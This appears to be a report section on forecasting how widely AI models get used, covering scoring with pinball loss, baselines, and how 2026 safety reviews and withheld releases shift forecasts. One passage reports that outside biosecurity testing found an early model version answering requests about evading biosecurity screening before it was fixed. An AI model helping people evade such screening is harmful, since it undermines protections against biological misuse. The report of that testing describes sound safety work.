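One model's outcome can't show whether a forecaster was right to give it a 40% chance of success. With ten models at 40% each, anything from one to seven successes would be consistent with the forecasts. With 100 models, the usual range is about 30 to 50, which is proportionally narrower. A useful test therefore needs many forecasts, and the forecaster has to choose the models before anyone knows how they will do.

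Existing datasets fail that condition because they contain mostly successes. Trišović's study, for example, left out language models with fewer than eight sentences reporting their use, which removed every model that scientists ignored. Zhou and colleagues tested their forecaster on 12 language models trending on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so the test didn't cover unpopular ones. The forecaster also predicted only five days of "likes" from the previous five, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict over years.

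A better list would include every model announced in a field during one year, whether or not anyone used it. A test of three-year forecasts for the 2026 models should wait until the end of 2029, three years after the last of them is announced. Scoring the early successes before then would introduce the same right truncation that distorts the data on laboratory techniques.

The forecaster also has to use only the data that existed on the forecast date. For AlphaFold 2, an analyst in January 2023 could have counted about 850 Protein Data Bank entries with an associated paper that used AlphaFold (*AlphaFold two years on*, 2024). The logistic fit by Sun and colleagues also used papers published later. Saving a dated copy of the data for each forecast prevents this kind of hindsight.

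Forecasting the number of users on a fixed date makes failures easier to score than forecasting the date of the thousandth user. A failed model has a number of users, perhaps 20, but it has no such date. Zhou and colleagues score forecasts of this kind with the pinball loss. If the forecaster is u sure that the outcome x will be no higher than q, the penalty is

u(x − q) if x is at least q, and (1 − u)(q − x) if it is lower

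For example, a forecaster may be 90% sure that no more than 2,000 people will use a model by month 36. If 2,500 people use it, the penalty is 0.9 × 500 = 450. If 1,500 use it, the penalty is 0.1 × 500 = 50. Setting the upper limit too low therefore brings a large penalty when more people use the model than expected, but setting every limit absurdly high still brings a small penalty each time. The score for the whole forecast is the average penalty over 99 values of u, from 1% to 99%.

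The score is of little use unless it is compared with another forecast's. When Zhou and colleagues forecast sales of 86 Intel processors one to eight weeks ahead, the Bass model's average error was 2.1 times that of their own method and 1.8 times that of a simpler method based on similar past products. This is good evidence for using past cases when a product has little history of its own. But successive Intel processors resemble one another much more than an enzyme-design model resembles a chatbot, so the advantage may be smaller for AI models. A forecaster should also compare any new method with the crude rule that each model ends up with the median number of users for its field. For most models that median is probably close to zero, which makes the rule hard to beat.

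### How 2026 changed the baseline

Until 2026, a forecaster could assume that a company would soon offer a newly announced hosted model to everyone. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, reports two exceptions from June. Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers. A presidential order that month also set up a voluntary pre-release review of up to 30 days for the most advanced models.

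The companies then began to hold models back on their own judgement. In September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*). Two days later, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

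OpenAI has also made its internal checks stricter. *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Models at that level need stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November a model had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release.

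Some of these measures delay the end of training instead of what follows it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In the enzyme example, such a rule would move the whole projection to a later date but leave the 30 months unchanged, because the count starts when training ends.

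Outside testing seems to add only weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the biosecurity group got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began. The group's work also led OpenAI to change the model. An early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them. A more serious problem could have taken much longer to fix.

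New laws require more work before release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, among other rules. The framework describes how the company models systemic risks before deployment. Companies can do much of this analysis while they finish and test a model, so the laws' separate effect on release dates will be hard to measure.

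For the enzyme model, the length of a review matters less than whether the company releases the model at all. A 30-day review on every route adds one month to the mean. If instead the company becomes more cautious, and 0.2 of the probability moves from the open route to the withheld one, the mean rises by

0.2 × 23 = 4.6 months

These changes also affect some models much more than others. The cybersecurity reviews concern the strongest general-purpose models, which mathematicians and programmers use through hosted services. A university laboratory that publishes a small enzyme model falls outside OpenAI's procedures. Biologists who rely on OpenAI's specialist models do face a lasting restriction. The October *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for OpenAI's newest life-science model.

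Access through other companies' software may also slow down. From 20 November, services that give users direct access to OpenAI's models need OpenAI's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Building a model into a program's own functions does not by itself require approval. A university portal that passes scientists' questions straight to a model might therefore have to apply, while a chemistry package with a built-in assistant might not.

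Other changes in 2026 speed up the spread. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers up to 200,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The next round has 50,000 grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. If a similar scheme gave the enzyme model 200 initial users instead of 100, it would put the model's spread about six months ahead at the faster growth rate, more than offsetting a 30-day review.

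It is too early to tell which restrictions belong in a business-as-usual forecast. OpenAI said in June that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra publicly in November. Company reviews seem more likely to last, because OpenAI has built them into its procedures and the laws require some of the same work. A forecaster in December 2026 could reasonably include a month or two of review for a leading general model and run a second projection in which staged access becomes permanent.

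### When to rebuild a forecast

The forecaster can account for most news by changing one input and keeping the rest. For example, if the company publishes the enzyme model's weights, the forecaster sets the open route to 100%, which gives about 24 months at the faster growth rate.

Usage data can then narrow down the growth rate. Twelve months after access begins, the projection has about 410 users at the faster rate and 220 at the slower one. A survey of 500 randomly chosen practitioners would include about 21 users at the faster rate and 11 at the slower one. Sampling error could easily produce 16 users instead of 21, or 15 instead of 11, so a result between 11 and 21 is no reason to change the projection. If 60 of the 500 used the model, the implied growth rate would be 2.8 a year (still assuming 100 initial users), and the forecaster should look for what the original inputs missed.

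A forecast needs rebuilding when its structure no longer fits. For example, a projection of Fable 5's spread made in early June assumed continued access, but the model was withdrawn within days. The enzyme projection would likewise need rebuilding if a licensing rule were introduced for biology models, or if a chatbot company added enzyme design to a product that 30% of the field already uses. In the second case, enzyme design could pass 1,000 users almost at once, while the original model still had fewer than 100.

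When building a new forecast, the forecaster should keep the old one and its date. If they replace it every time the news changes, their latest forecast will always look sensible, but nobody will be able to check how well the earlier ones did. Even if the developer departed from the assumed release terms, the forecaster can still score the probability they originally assigned to business as usual.
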